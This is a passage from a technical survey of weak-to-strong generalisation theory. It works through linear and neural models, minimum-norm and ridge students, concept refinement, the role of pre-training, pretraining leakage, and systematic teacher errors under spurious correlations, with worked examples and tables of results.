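**A better starting point.** Moniri and Hassani also study two small neural networks that learn their features. The true function has an easy part and a hard part. Their example is conversation in an unfamiliar language, where vocabulary and grammar are easy but specific to the task, and logical reasoning is hard but useful for many tasks. After one gradient step on true labels, the teacher's weights pick up the easy direction but not the hard one. The student already has the hard direction from pre-training, and one step on the teacher's pseudo-labels adds the easy one. The theorem shows that the student's weights line up with both directions, but it doesn't show that the student's predictions are better. With much more training,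 the student might lose the hard direction.

### The number of pseudo-labels as a filter

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Zeinalpour and Najafi, removes all of these advantages. The teacher and student have the same p features and the same training rule, minimum-norm interpolation, with no penalty or early stopping. The teacher fits n true labels, where n is less than p. The student fits N pseudo-labels on fresh inputs, and only N is left to vary.

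Minimum-norm interpolation never gives weight to a direction that is perpendicular to all of its training inputs, because that would make the weights larger without changing any prediction on those inputs. The student must also agree with the teacher on every input it sees. Together these requirements give

student's weights = P × teacher's weights,

where P is the projection onto the space spanned by the student's N inputs. If N is at least p, the inputs span everything, P changes nothing, and the student is an exact copy of its teacher. If N is smaller, the student keeps an N-dimensional part of the teacher's weights and loses the rest.

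The student has to be trained on inputs that the teacher was not trained on. A minimum-norm teacher's weights lie in the span of its training inputs, so a student trained on the teacher's labels for those same inputs would reproduce the teacher.

The student loses part of the teacher's weight on every direction, but more on some than on others. In the review example, with one pseudo-label for either (3, 1) or (3, −1), the student keeps on average 90% of the teacher's weight on tone and 10% of its weight on length. These shares add up to 1, the number of pseudo-labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that for Gaussian features the shares always add up to N, and that higher-variance directions never get a smaller share than lower-variance ones.

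For the teacher with weights (1, 0.5), this filter does more harm than good, because the student's total error is 0.385, compared with the teacher's 0.25. The average student has weights (0.9, 0.05), which would give an error of only 0.0925, but no actual student has those weights. With a single label, the student can't separate the effect of tone from that of length, so it attributes part of each to the other, which adds 0.2925 to the error.

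### The equal-variance case

When all the features have the same variance, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Let **t** be the teacher's weights and **b** the true weights, and let the features be Gaussian with variance 1. The student's error is then the squared length of P**t** − **b**, which is

‖P**t**‖² − 2 **b**·P**t** + ‖**b**‖².

Because P is a projection, ‖P**t**‖² equals **t**·P**t**. No direction is special, so on average P keeps a share N/p of everything, and the student's expected error is

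(N/p) × (‖**t**‖² − 2 **t**·**b**) + ‖**b**‖².

The teacher's error is the same expression without the factor N/p. Subtracting gives

expected gain = (1 − N/p) × (‖**t**‖² − 2 **t**·**b**).

Predicting zero for every input gives an error of ‖**b**‖², so the second bracket is the teacher's error minus this error. The student can improve on the teacher only if the teacher does worse than predicting zero.

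The student's expected error is a weighted average of the teacher's error, with weight N/p, and the error of predicting zero, with weight 1 − N/p. Suppose N is half of p and predicting zero gives an error of 1. A teacher with an error of 0.5 then produces a student with an error of 0.75, and a teacher with an error of 3 produces a student with an error of 2. The second student improves on its teacher, but both do worse than predicting zero.

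Zeinalpour and Najafi state that no gain is possible with equal variances unless there is a ridge penalty, because the projection weakens signal and error alike. That is slightly too strong. In their own formula for the gain, setting all the variances to 1 gives

n × (1 − N/p) × [σ²/(p − n) − 1],

which is positive when the noise variance σ² exceeds p − n. With 400 features and 200 true labels, σ² would have to exceed 200, half the variance of the signal. Moniri and Hassani's formula gives the same condition when both penalties shrink to zero. So the exception is real, but it covers only teachers that are worse than predicting zero.

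### When variances fall off

A useful gain therefore requires unequal variances. Zeinalpour and Najafi let the variance of the i-th direction be i^(−α), so a larger α means a steeper decline. The true weights are equally large in every direction on average, and n is a fixed share of p. As p grows, the answer depends on α and on whether N grows too:

| Decline in variance | N is a fixed share of p | N stays fixed, with little noise |
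|---|---|---|
| 1 < α < 2 | Gain at every share below 1 | Loss when N is small, gain above a threshold |
| 2 < α ≤ 2.41 | Gain only above a critical share | No gain at any N |

(The exact upper limit is 1 + √2. The first column assumes some label noise.)

The dividing line at α = 2 comes from two opposing effects, which are easiest to see when N is large but still much smaller than p. Most of the teacher's noise then lies in low-variance directions that the student drops, which removes that noise from the student's weights. But the pseudo-labels still contain it, and fitting them exactly, as the student must, adds new errors in the directions it keeps. These errors add up to α − 1 times the noise it dropped, so the net reduction is a fraction 2 − α of the teacher's noise. This is 20% for α = 1.8, and for α above 2 the student ends up with more noise than its teacher.

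With little noise and α below 2, the smallest useful number of pseudo-labels is about

[c / ((2 − α)V)]^(1/(α − 1)),

where V is the part of the teacher's error that comes from label noise and c depends only on α. A noisier teacher therefore needs fewer pseudo-labels before its student overtakes it, since there is more for the student to filter out.

The results for N much smaller than p rest on an assumption. The general formula for the gain comes from a theory in which N and p grow in proportion, and Zeinalpour and Najafi assume that it still applies when they don't. Their simulations, with 400 features and 200 true labels, are reassuring:

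| α | σ² | Error of predicting zero | Teacher's error | Useful N, by formula | Useful N, in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 | Above 15 | Above 17 |
| 1.8 | 2 | 1.9 | 3.6 | All | All |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Above 34 | Above 38 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.1 | Below 4 or above 28 | Below 3 or above 29 |

(N is below 400 throughout. The two error columns are calculated from the paper's formulas.)

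The formula in the table is the full one for 400 features. The simple threshold formula is much less accurate here, giving about 31 pseudo-labels in the top row, roughly twice the true number.

In both rows with σ² = 2, the teacher is again worse than predicting zero. This is probably why two or three pseudo-labels can help in the bottom row, because even a student that has learned almost nothing can beat such a teacher. The rows with σ² = 0.5 are more interesting, because those teachers have learned something and their students still improve on them.

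The improvement is modest, though. In the top row, the best student trains on around 100 pseudo-labels and has an error of roughly 0.7, compared with the teacher's 0.9. A teacher with a well-chosen ridge penalty would have an error of about 0.12 with the same 200 true labels. Limiting the number of pseudo-labels regularises the student, but rather poorly, because the student still has to fit every label it gets.

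### Two bottlenecks

Zeinalpour and Najafi reintroduce a difference in capacity, using the linear random features of Medvedev and colleagues. The true function depends only on a group of high-variance input coordinates, and the remaining coordinates each have low variance. As in Medvedev and colleagues' work, the teacher's only limitation is that it has too few random features. The student has its own independently drawn random features, but it trains to convergence instead of stopping early.

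If the student has more features and more pseudo-labels than there are input coordinates, it copies its teacher exactly. It can improve on the teacher only if it has fewer features or fewer pseudo-labels than input coordinates. But if either number is below the number of coordinates that carry the signal, the student can't recover the signal and does worse than its teacher.

One of their simulations has 400 input coordinates, 20 of which carry the signal, and a teacher with 16 random features. The formulas give two separate ranges in which the student gains, whichever quantity varies:

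| Held fixed | The student gains with |
|---|---|
| 320 student features | 45 to 143 pseudo-labels, or at least 649 |
| 200 pseudo-labels | 26 to 94 student features, or more than 430 |

Zeinalpour and Najafi call the scarcer resource the *active bottleneck*. It determines how much of the teacher's error the student filters out, so it must be neither too small nor too large. The other resource only reduces random error in the student's fit, so more of it is better. With 320 features, for example, adding features helps when there are 100 pseudo-labels, because the pseudo-labels are the bottleneck, while adding pseudo-labels helps when there are 1,000, because the features are then the bottleneck.

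Between the two ranges, the student does worse than its teacher. It does worst when the number of pseudo-labels equals the number of features, because it can then only just fit every label and often needs huge weights to do so. The simulations match the formulas closely except near this point.

Even within the useful ranges, the student can't correct all of the teacher's errors. A teacher with 16 features can capture at most four fifths of a signal spread over 20 equally important coordinates. The pseudo-labels contain no information about the rest, so the student can only remove errors that the teacher added in the low-variance coordinates.

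In this model, the student can improve on its teacher only if it has more random features. Identical features were enough in the previous model because the teacher had fitted noisy labels, and a second round of the same training could remove some of that noise. Here the teacher has no label noise to remove, and a student with equally few random features would presumably add as much error as it removed.

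### Lower error without better answers

Wu and Sahai concluded that a student identical to its teacher can't improve on it in classification. Most of the gains in this section are in squared error, which shrinking a prediction can reduce without changing the prediction's sign.

Suppose the true score equals a single feature, and the teacher gives that feature the correct weight of 1 but also gives a weight of 0.5 to each of ten irrelevant features. All the features are Gaussian with variance 1, so the teacher's squared error is 2.5. With unlimited pseudo-labels, a student trained with a suitable ridge penalty learns the teacher's weights multiplied by 2/7, which reduces the squared error to 0.71. But the student is no more accurate than the teacher at predicting whether the score is positive, because the two models give every input the same sign. Both are right 68% of the time.

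Unequal variances change this. If the teacher in the review example had weights of 1 on tone and 4 on length, its score would have the wrong sign whenever tone and length disagree, which is half the time. A student with a ridge penalty of 1 would have weights of 0.9 and 2, and its score would always have the right sign. The student can improve on the teacher with the same features and a second round of shrinkage because the penalty shrinks the weight on length much more than the weight on tone.

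So a student of equal capacity can improve on its teacher's answers as well as its squared error, if training favours the directions that contain the true signal. Wu and Sahai's setting also has such directions, which is another reason to doubt their negative conclusion.

### Do language models show the same limit?

In the linear model, a student with the same features as its teacher becomes a copy of the teacher if it trains on too many pseudo-labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a large study by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, as evidence of a similar decline in language models.

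Busbridge and colleagues report that students larger than their teachers outperform them once the compute budget is large enough. This advantage could grow at first and later shrink, but a finding that bigger budgets help can't by itself support an upper limit on pseudo-labels.

Even a clear decline wouldn't show that this mechanism was responsible. Burns and colleagues expected a student trained naively on unlimited data to end up imitating its teacher, which would also make early stopping matter. The students were also larger than their teachers, so the results provide little evidence about models of equal capacity.

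The study gives better evidence on whether having a teacher helps at all. Every student with 198 million parameters did better with a teacher than the same model trained without one. At 1.82 billion parameters, this was true only of students whose teachers had been trained with 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Past a certain point, improving the teacher made the student worse, apparently because the teacher became harder for the student to imitate.

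## What does pre-training have to supply?

Most of the theorems so far treat the student's features as fixed and assume that they are good. Charikar and colleagues assume that the features can express the truth, and Wu and Sahai assume that the true direction has far more variance than almost all the others. For a language model, pre-training has to make such assumptions true. A theory with fixed features can't explain how pre-training does this, or what happens to a student whose features are bad. Yao and colleagues raise this objection in a review of the earlier theories, and find that most of them assume good pre-training in some form.

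According to the *elicitation* account, the strong model already has the ability to do the task from pre-training, and the weak labels only indicate which of its many abilities is wanted. Burns and colleagues proposed this in their original paper, arguing, for example, that a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell to some extent whether the code follows the user's instructions, so a weak supervisor doesn't have to teach it that.

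### Is the knowledge already there?

If pre-training already supplies the ability to do a task, a short prompt should bring out much of it. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven language tasks by prompting models with five correctly labelled examples instead of fine-tuning the models. Small models did poorly, but the largest were competitive with fine-tuned models on many tasks.

Five examples with the teacher's labels worked less well than five with true labels. So either the labels do more than identify the task, or the wrong ones make it harder to identify.

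In another test, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations used for reward modelling, without showing it which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even against a ceiling that had the same extra training. The extra step contained no preference labels, so it probably helped by making relevant knowledge easier to use. (Some of the replies came from humans or stronger models, which may also have helped.)

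But knowledge alone isn't enough. Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question, giving the teacher's answer and asking for the student's own. With the same student model as before, average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term. The student could now fit the pseudo-labels easily by copying the answer in the prompt, and it did that instead of using its own knowledge.

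The teacher may also contribute knowledge that the student lacks, which a pure elicitation account leaves out. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that learns from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reaches 75%. If the two models make their mistakes independently, at least one of them is right on 88% of the questions, so a student that combines what both know could outperform either.

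### Choosing between concepts

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) models elicitation mathematically. It treats the strong model as a mixture of *concepts*, or different ways of answering the same question, such as in the usual assistant's voice or in a pirate's. The strong model has a good version of every concept but lacks information about which one is wanted. The teacher's answers use the right concept but do it badly.

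In one of their examples, the task is to answer questions like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, the teacher, Falcon-7B, replies in pirate style that it was John Wayne. The right answer is Paul Newman. A good student would learn the style and ignore the mistake.

In the theory, each concept is a linear predictor with its own weights. Suppose there are two concepts and three uncorrelated features of variance 1:

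| Predictor | Weights | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted concept (the truth) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Other concept | (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Strong model before training, an equal mixture | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Weak teacher | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.4 |

A student that fits unlimited pseudo-labels copies the teacher and has an error of 0.4. In practice, fine-tuning is brief and leaves the student somewhere between its starting point and the teacher. Somerstep and colleagues represent this with a penalty η on moving away from the starting point, and prove that

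student's error ≥ [1/(1 + η)]² × teacher's error + [η/(1 + η)]² × starting error + a term that is never negative.

No choice of η makes the right-hand side zero, because both the teacher and the starting point are biased. The two biases cannot cancel because the theory assumes that the teacher's weights do not overlap with the unwanted concepts.

**Refinement.** Somerstep and colleagues propose a different use of the weak labels:

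1. Put some of the teacher's question-and-answer pairs into the strong model's prompt.
2. Ask the strong model a new question, and keep its answer as a refined label.
3. Repeat this for many questions, then fine-tune the strong model on the refined labels.

The examples in the prompt let the strong model infer which concept is wanted. They don't have to be correct, as long as they fit the wanted concept better than the other concepts. In the table, the teacher's squared distance is 0.4 from the wanted concept and 2 from the other. After enough examples, the strong model should settle on the wanted concept and answer with its own, better version of it.

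The main theorem bounds the error of a student trained on refined labels, up to a constant factor, by

dσ²/n_refined + sum over wrong concepts of (prior ratio) × e^(−ρ × n_prompt).

Here d is the number of features, σ² is the noise in the strong model's answers, and n_refined and n_prompt are the numbers of refined labels and of examples in each prompt. The prior ratio compares the weights the strong model initially gives the wrong and right concepts. For a biased teacher, ρ = c²/(36σ²), where c measures how closely the teacher's weights match the truth. In the example, c is 0.8, so if σ² is 0.1, the second term is 0.17 with 10 examples in the prompt, 0.03 with 20 and 0.001 with 40. A worse teacher only increases the number of examples the prompt needs.

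The theorem assumes that the strong model updates its probabilities for the concept exactly according to Bayes' rule, treating each example as independent evidence. Somerstep and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption for a real language model.

**Results.** They tested the method with small open models as teachers and GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini as students. In the pirate task, another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for content and for style. Plain fine-tuning taught the style but lowered the content score well below that of the untrained student, and worse teachers did more damage. Refinement kept the content score close to its original level. For GPT-4o-mini on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, they also compared refinement with two versions of methods from Burns and colleagues:

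| Method | Content, Llama 2 teacher | Style, Llama 2 teacher | Content, Falcon teacher | Style, Falcon teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Chain of models, via GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.8 | 8.4 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Stand-in for the confidence term | 7.9 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 3.6 |

(They couldn't change GPT-4o-mini's training objective. Their stand-in trained it on two answers to each question, one from the teacher and one of its own.)

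The pirate task suits the theory unusually well because style and accuracy are separate and any large model can already talk like a pirate. Mathematics is a harder test. Plain fine-tuning often left GPT-3.5-Turbo substantially worse at maths problems than before training, while refinement improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from refined labels.

In a follow-up, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) show that refinement also leaves some bias. If the number of examples in the prompt is fixed, the strong model usually still gives some weight to wrong concepts, and increasing the number of refined labels doesn't change that. They prove that an idealised method can avoid this bias. It separates the strong model's concepts, uses the weak data to identify how often each is wanted, and combines the strong model's versions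 in those proportions. This works only if the teacher's version of each concept is still recognisable. In a toy test, they clustered the strong model's answers by persona and fine-tuned the model on the cluster most similar to the teacher's answers. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy. They don't expect this approach to be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

### Why plain fine-tuning works in other theories

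Somerstep and colleagues contrast their negative result with theories in which plain fine-tuning succeeds. The results are compatible, mainly because they use different standards of success.

The lower bound keeps the student's error above zero, but the student can still beat its teacher, which is the usual definition of weak-to-strong generalisation. In the example, a student halfway between its starting point and its teacher has weights (0.65, 0.25, 0.3) and an error of 0.275, lower than the teacher's 0.4 and the student's initial 0.5. The teacher and the initial student are wrong in different directions, so their average is closer to the truth than either.

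The theories also differ in which students training can produce. The plain student here can use any weights, including the teacher's. Charikar and colleagues' student has to stay within a convex class that contains the truth but may exclude the teacher. Somerstep and colleagues use the same geometry to motivate refinement. If the student had to be a weighted average of the two concepts, the closest it could get to the teacher would be (0.9, 0.1, 0), with an error of 0.02. The misfit would be 0.38, equal to the gain, as in the projection account. In this sense, refinement is a way to impose the restriction that the earlier theorem assumes.

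Numerical labels also don't allow the kind of correction that Lang and colleagues describe. If the teacher's numerical answers are all consistently off, the student has no correct majority to learn from.

Somerstep and colleagues also argue that weak-to-strong generalisation has occurred only if the trained student beats the strong model as it was before training. This standard is sensible for anyone who already has the strong model, but most of the theory doesn't use it.

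### A head start on the right direction

None of this explains what happens when the knowledge is missing. Yao and colleagues study that case with a student that has to learn a single direction. The true answer to an input **x** is

y = f(**v**\* · **x**),

where **v**\* is the direction that matters and f is a known nonlinear function. The teacher uses the same f with a somewhat wrong direction. The student starts from some direction of its own and takes one gradient step on each pseudo-label.

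The function f is chosen to have no linear or quadratic trend on average, like z³ − 3z when z is a standard Gaussian variable. This makes the right direction very hard to find from scratch. If the student's direction has correlation m with the right one, the useful part of the gradient shrinks like m² or faster. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions has a correlation of about 0.01, so the useful part is about 0.0001. Plain gradient descent would need on the order of 10,000², or 100 million, examples to move away from a random start, while the theory allows only a fixed multiple of 10,000.

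Yao and colleagues use an existing result to show that a randomly initialised strong model makes no progress in this setting, even with true labels. So a student without pre-training fails because it learns almost nothing, not because it imitates its teacher's systematic errors. The teacher does better only because, in the theory, it has a direction that is already partly right.

The paper represents pre-training as principal component analysis on unlabelled inputs. The inputs vary most along one direction **v**, and the student starts from its estimate of **v**. This helps only if **v** is close enough to **v**\*. Principal component analysis can't tell a direction from its opposite, so the student uses the weak labels to choose between them. This is a pure case of elicitation, because the labels supply only the sign of a direction learned in pre-training.

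Near the truth, the pull of the training objective towards **v**\* satisfies

pull ≥ μ × distance² − φ × distance.

The first term is the pull of the truth, and φ limits how far the teacher's errors can push the student away. If the student starts close enough, the main theorem guarantees that it stays in this region with high probability. Its expected squared distance from the truth is then at most a weighted average of two quantities, plus terms that vanish as the number of dimensions grows. One is the squared distance at the edge of the region, whose share shrinks with each step. The other is the floor

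7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²,

where δ is the step size and G measures the noise in each step.

The theorem does not prove that the student beats its teacher. The objective does not move a student that is already at the teacher's direction, because that student fits every pseudo-label. So if the teacher also lies in the region, the inequality above puts the teacher within φ/μ of the truth, and its squared distance is at most φ²/μ², half of the floor guaranteed for the student. The theorem implies a gain only when the student starts inside the region and the teacher lies outside it.

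In the simulations, students did beat their teacher after 30 training steps, but only when **v** was sufficiently aligned with the truth. With 2,000 steps, students that started with a correlation of 0.7 or more quickly overtook the teacher, then levelled off and slowly drifted back towards the teacher's error. A student that started at 0.1 never overtook it. Training also worked from starting points up to about 50 degrees from the truth, whereas the proof covers only those within about 0.6 to 6 degrees, depending on f.

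These students resemble the compromise between the two concepts because they start with one set of errors and move towards a teacher with different errors. On the way, they can get closer to the truth.

Yao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models, using 154 pre-training snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The teachers were 1-billion-parameter models from the same families, and the tasks were to predict which replies people would judge more helpful or more harmless. Students trained from the first 15 or so snapshots of Pythia-6.9B did not beat their teacher on helpfulness. Performance improved with later snapshots, then levelled off and fluctuated.

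This shows that having more parameters doesn't make a model strong, but it isn't a very specific test of the theory, because an early snapshot has learned little about language and almost any account would predict failure.

They also measured how well a linear classifier could read the relevant concepts from each snapshot's features. On the harmlessness task, this measure explained about 90% of the variation in Pythia students' performance and predicted it better than the pre-training loss did. Part of this relationship is expected, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on frozen features and so couldn't use information that a linear classifier can't read.

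Yao and colleagues call pre-training essential for weak-to-strong generalisation in language models. They acknowledge that the effect occurs without pre-training in some simplified settings, such as Medvedev and colleagues' random feature models with early stopping and Oh and colleagues' nonlinear network.

### Finding one feature and keeping the rest

In the previous model, pre-training supplies almost the whole answer. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes that it supplies less. In this paper, pre-training gives the strong model only a particular s-dimensional subspace that contains the feature for each task, where s is much smaller than the number of input dimensions d.

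The true score of a chatbot reply is a sum of contributions from several tasks, each depending on one feature. The student is a two-layer network with a separate group of hidden units for each task, and the teacher is a smaller network that specialises in one target task. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student generates an input, nearly always within the target task's subspace.
2. The teacher scores it.
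3. The algorithm clips the score z to a narrow range and replaces it with z × e^z.
4. Every hidden unit in the student takes a small gradient step, so that the student's output increases on inputs with positive transformed scores and decreases on those with negative ones.

The third step deals with the target score's lack of a linear or quadratic trend, the same difficulty as before. For small z, the transformed score is about z + z², and the z² term does have a quadratic trend. When the target score is a pure degree-four pattern, this trend makes the useful part of the gradient proportional to a unit's alignment with the target feature instead of to the cube of that alignment. If s is 128, a typical unit starts with an alignment of about 0.09, so its signal becomes roughly 128 times stronger, ignoring constants.

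Awano and Suzuki prove that a fixed fraction of the target units then align with the target feature after about s^1.5 steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of input dimensions doesn't matter, because training happens almost entirely within the subspace.

This requires the share of generated inputs outside the target subspace to be small compared with 1/√s, which is about 9% when s is 128. The theorem also can't guarantee an alignment error below the largest of three quantities:

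- the misalignment of the teacher's own units
- the error in the teacher's scores
- the share of inputs outside the target subspace.

So Awano and Suzuki don't show that the student beats its teacher at the target task. They say it surpasses the teacher because it learns the target feature and keeps its features for other tasks, which the teacher never had. Keeping those features is useful, but PGR measures only performance on the target task.

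The other features are preserved because the inputs hardly vary in the directions those features depend on. The proof also requires the target task to have relatively few hidden units or a relatively large weight in the total score.

Awano and Suzuki also analyse ordinary fine-tuning on true scores, with inputs spread evenly over all d dimensions. In that setting, units for related tasks can turn towards the target feature and lose their own. In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and two related tasks, weak-to-strong training brought suitably initialised target units to an alignment of about 0.95 in 10,000 steps, while the other task's units kept an alignment of about 1 with their own feature. The target units still hadn't converged after 20 million steps of ordinary fine-tuning, and the other task's units had reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the wrong feature.

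This doesn't show that weak labels are better than true ones. The two methods also differ in their inputs and in how they transform the scores, and the narrow inputs account for much of the difference in their results. The same algorithm would presumably do at least as well with true scores.

The result also covers only the first layer. If the output layer were then trained on the teacher's scores, which contain no information about the other tasks, Awano and Suzuki expect its weights for those tasks to shrink to zero, so the student would still have the features but no longer use them. They suggest penalising changes to the output layer to prevent this.

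### Were the answers in the pre-training data?

If weak labels bring out what pre-training taught, it matters whether the pre-training data included the test questions or similar ones. Burns and colleagues call this problem *pretraining leakage*. Their models were pre-trained on a vast amount of human writing, which very likely included science questions similar to those in SciQ, one of their datasets. A student model might recall the answers to such questions once it recognises the type of question.

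Leakage could make PGR misleadingly high. Suppose half the questions in a test were in the student's pre-training data:

| Questions | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in pre-training | 60% | 96% | 100% | 0.90 |
| New | 60% | 64% | 80% | 0.20 |
| All | 60% | 80% | 90% | 0.67 |

(These numbers are invented.)

The overall PGR of 0.67 would be a poor predictor of PGR on new problems. Leakage doesn't always raise PGR, because it can also raise the teacher's score and the ceiling.

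Burns and colleagues are more concerned about future systems. Even if no test question leaked, a model pre-trained on human writing has seen what human-level answers look like, but not superhuman ones. A superhuman model might have learned its abilities in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, and weak labels might be worse at bringing out those abilities.

They ran one experiment without this problem. The teacher was the image classifier AlexNet, and the students used features from DINO, a method that learns from images without any labels. The researchers trained a linear classifier on those features, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs:

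| Student's features | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

DINO was pre-trained without class labels, so the students couldn't have recalled the answers. Weak-to-strong generalisation therefore doesn't depend on labels leaking into pre-training, although this evidence comes from a single dataset with frozen features.

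Synthetic experiments by Charikar and colleagues support the same conclusion. They drew their 100 test tasks at random after pre-training had finished, so no solutions could have leaked into the pre-training data. But the pre-training tasks came from the same family, which gave the student unusually relevant features.

Neither test shows how much leakage inflates the results for language models. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompts work best on tasks that resemble the pre-training text. If so, the strong prompting results are weaker evidence for elicitation than they seem. Measuring PGR on questions written after the student's pre-training data was collected would be a more direct check.

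## What happens when the teacher's errors are systematic?

Knowledge from pre-training can help a student resist wrong labels, but consistent errors can outweigh it. Suppose there are many kinds of review, and the student gives each kind a single answer, which is the majority vote of the pseudo-labels it has seen for that kind. Two teachers each get 20% of labels wrong. One flips labels at random, while the other mislabels every review of certain kinds, such as sarcastic ones, and labels the rest correctly. In the last two columns, the student's knowledge from pre-training adds two votes for the right answer.

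| Pseudo-labels per kind | Random errors | Consistent errors | Random errors, with prior knowledge | Consistent errors, with prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 0.8% | 20% |
| 5 | 6% | 20% | 0.7% | 20% |
| 11 | 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 20% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% | 20% |

(The figures are the student's expected error rates.)

More pseudo-labels correct the random errors but never the consistent ones. The student in the last column starts with the right answers and loses a fifth of them after three labels per kind. From the pseudo-labels alone, the student can't tell the teacher's mistake about sarcasm from a real exception that it should learn.

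Real teachers usually make some systematic errors. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out that penalties on large weights bias a model's predictions, and that deep networks favour smooth patterns over rapidly varying ones. A student trained to match such a teacher can reproduce these errors no matter how much data it gets.

### Same accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues ran a similar comparison on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. They trained linear teachers on only the first k features that a mid-sized language model uses to represent each question. A student with all the features could copy any of these teachers exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than its teachers, and it agreed with them much more often than they were right.

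They then replaced the teachers' labels with true labels, flipping enough of them at random to match each teacher's accuracy. Students trained on these labels were far more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third test, they added random flips to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features. The student was nearly as accurate as the teacher's original labels, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

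For several language datasets, they also made sets of labels with the same accuracy as a real weak model's but different errors. One set was wrong on the longest questions, one on the shortest, one on random questions, and others on questions that the strong ceiling found especially hard or easy. PGR varied widely between these sets. Students learned errors on the longest questions much faster than a real weak model's errors, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. A real weak model's errors therefore seem to fall between the easiest and the hardest to copy.

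A teacher is also likely to be right about easy examples and wrong about hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested a favourable version of this by fine-tuning models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, whereas a real weak teacher would also give wrong labels for hard ones. The puzzles have difficulty ratings based on how people do on them, and the upper limit for training puzzles was set at different ratings between 800 and 1,300. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated 2,000 or more they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

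### When most of the data shares a misleading pattern

Photographs of cows usually show pasture and photographs of camels usually show desert, so a classifier can label most of them correctly by looking at the background. This is a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that holds in most of the data but doesn't determine the right answer. Images with the usual background form the majority group, and a camel on grass belongs to the minority group.

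*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) extends Dong and colleagues' theory of variance reduction to such data. Each input has core features, which determine the answer, and group features, which depend on whether the input belongs to the minority. Both models can express the correct answer using the core features alone. They can also use products of core and group features, so what they predict from the animal can change with the background. The student has at most as many of these products as the teacher.

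The minority can make up a different share of each dataset. Call its share L in the teacher's labelled data, U in the student's unlabelled data and T in the test data. If the two models' group features are unrelated and pseudo-labels are unlimited, the theorems give

teacher's error = E × [p + r(T − L)²],

student's error = E × [1 + r(U − L)²].

Here E is the variance of the label noise times the number of core features, divided by the number of true labels. The teacher has p versions of the core features, where p is at least 2: the plain one and one for each group feature. The separation r is the squared distance between the two groups in the teacher's group features, divided by the variance within a group.

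The term with U − L arises because a fitted model, like a fitted line, is most reliable near the average of its training data. The student can't express how the teacher's errors vary with the background, so it learns their average over the backgrounds in its own data. The student always improves on its teacher when U equals L, because that average then falls where the teacher is most reliable, but when U differs from L it can do worse even with unlimited pseudo-labels. In one of the paper's examples, L is 40%, U is 10% and the test data is balanced. With p = 2, the student does worse than its teacher when r is above 12.5.

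This example depends on an omission in the formulas. They account for the average background in each dataset, but not for the variation between the two groups within it. Labelled data with a 40% minority contains plenty of both backgrounds, which limits the teacher's errors on either. Including that variation changes the result for p = 2 and r = 20:

| Model | Published formulas | With variation between groups |
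|---|---|---|
| Teacher, L = 40% | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| Student, U = 40% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Student, U = 25% | 1.45 | 1.08 |
| Student, U = 10% | 2.80 | 1.31 |

(Errors are in units of E, on balanced test data. The last column is a calculation from the paper's definitions for a student whose features carry no information about the groups. Both columns assume many more true labels than features.)

In the corrected version, a mismatch still reduces this student's gain, but it cannot make the student worse than its teacher on balanced test data. Liu and colleagues report simulations that match the published formulas, so the simulations may leave out the same variation.

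The model also leaves out the most worrying kind of spurious correlation, in which the teacher has firmly learned to call camels on grass cows. The model's teacher is only unsure about those camels. It can express the truth, and all of its errors come from noise in a limited number of labels, so with enough true labels it would make no errors, however small the minority.

### Testing the mismatch on images

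Liu and colleagues tested their predictions on four image datasets, with ten teacher–student pairs drawn from five pre-trained models. They trained only the final layer of each model. In one set of tests, they trained the teacher on balanced data and raised the minority's share of the student's unlabelled data. In the other, they trained the teacher on the original imbalanced data and raised that share to 50%.

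| Dataset | Majority groups | Minority share in original data | Balanced teacher: pairs whose gain rose | Imbalanced teacher: pairs whose gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water, landbirds on land | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | Young women, old men | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | Cats indoors, dogs outdoors | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | Objects on backgrounds typical of their class | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

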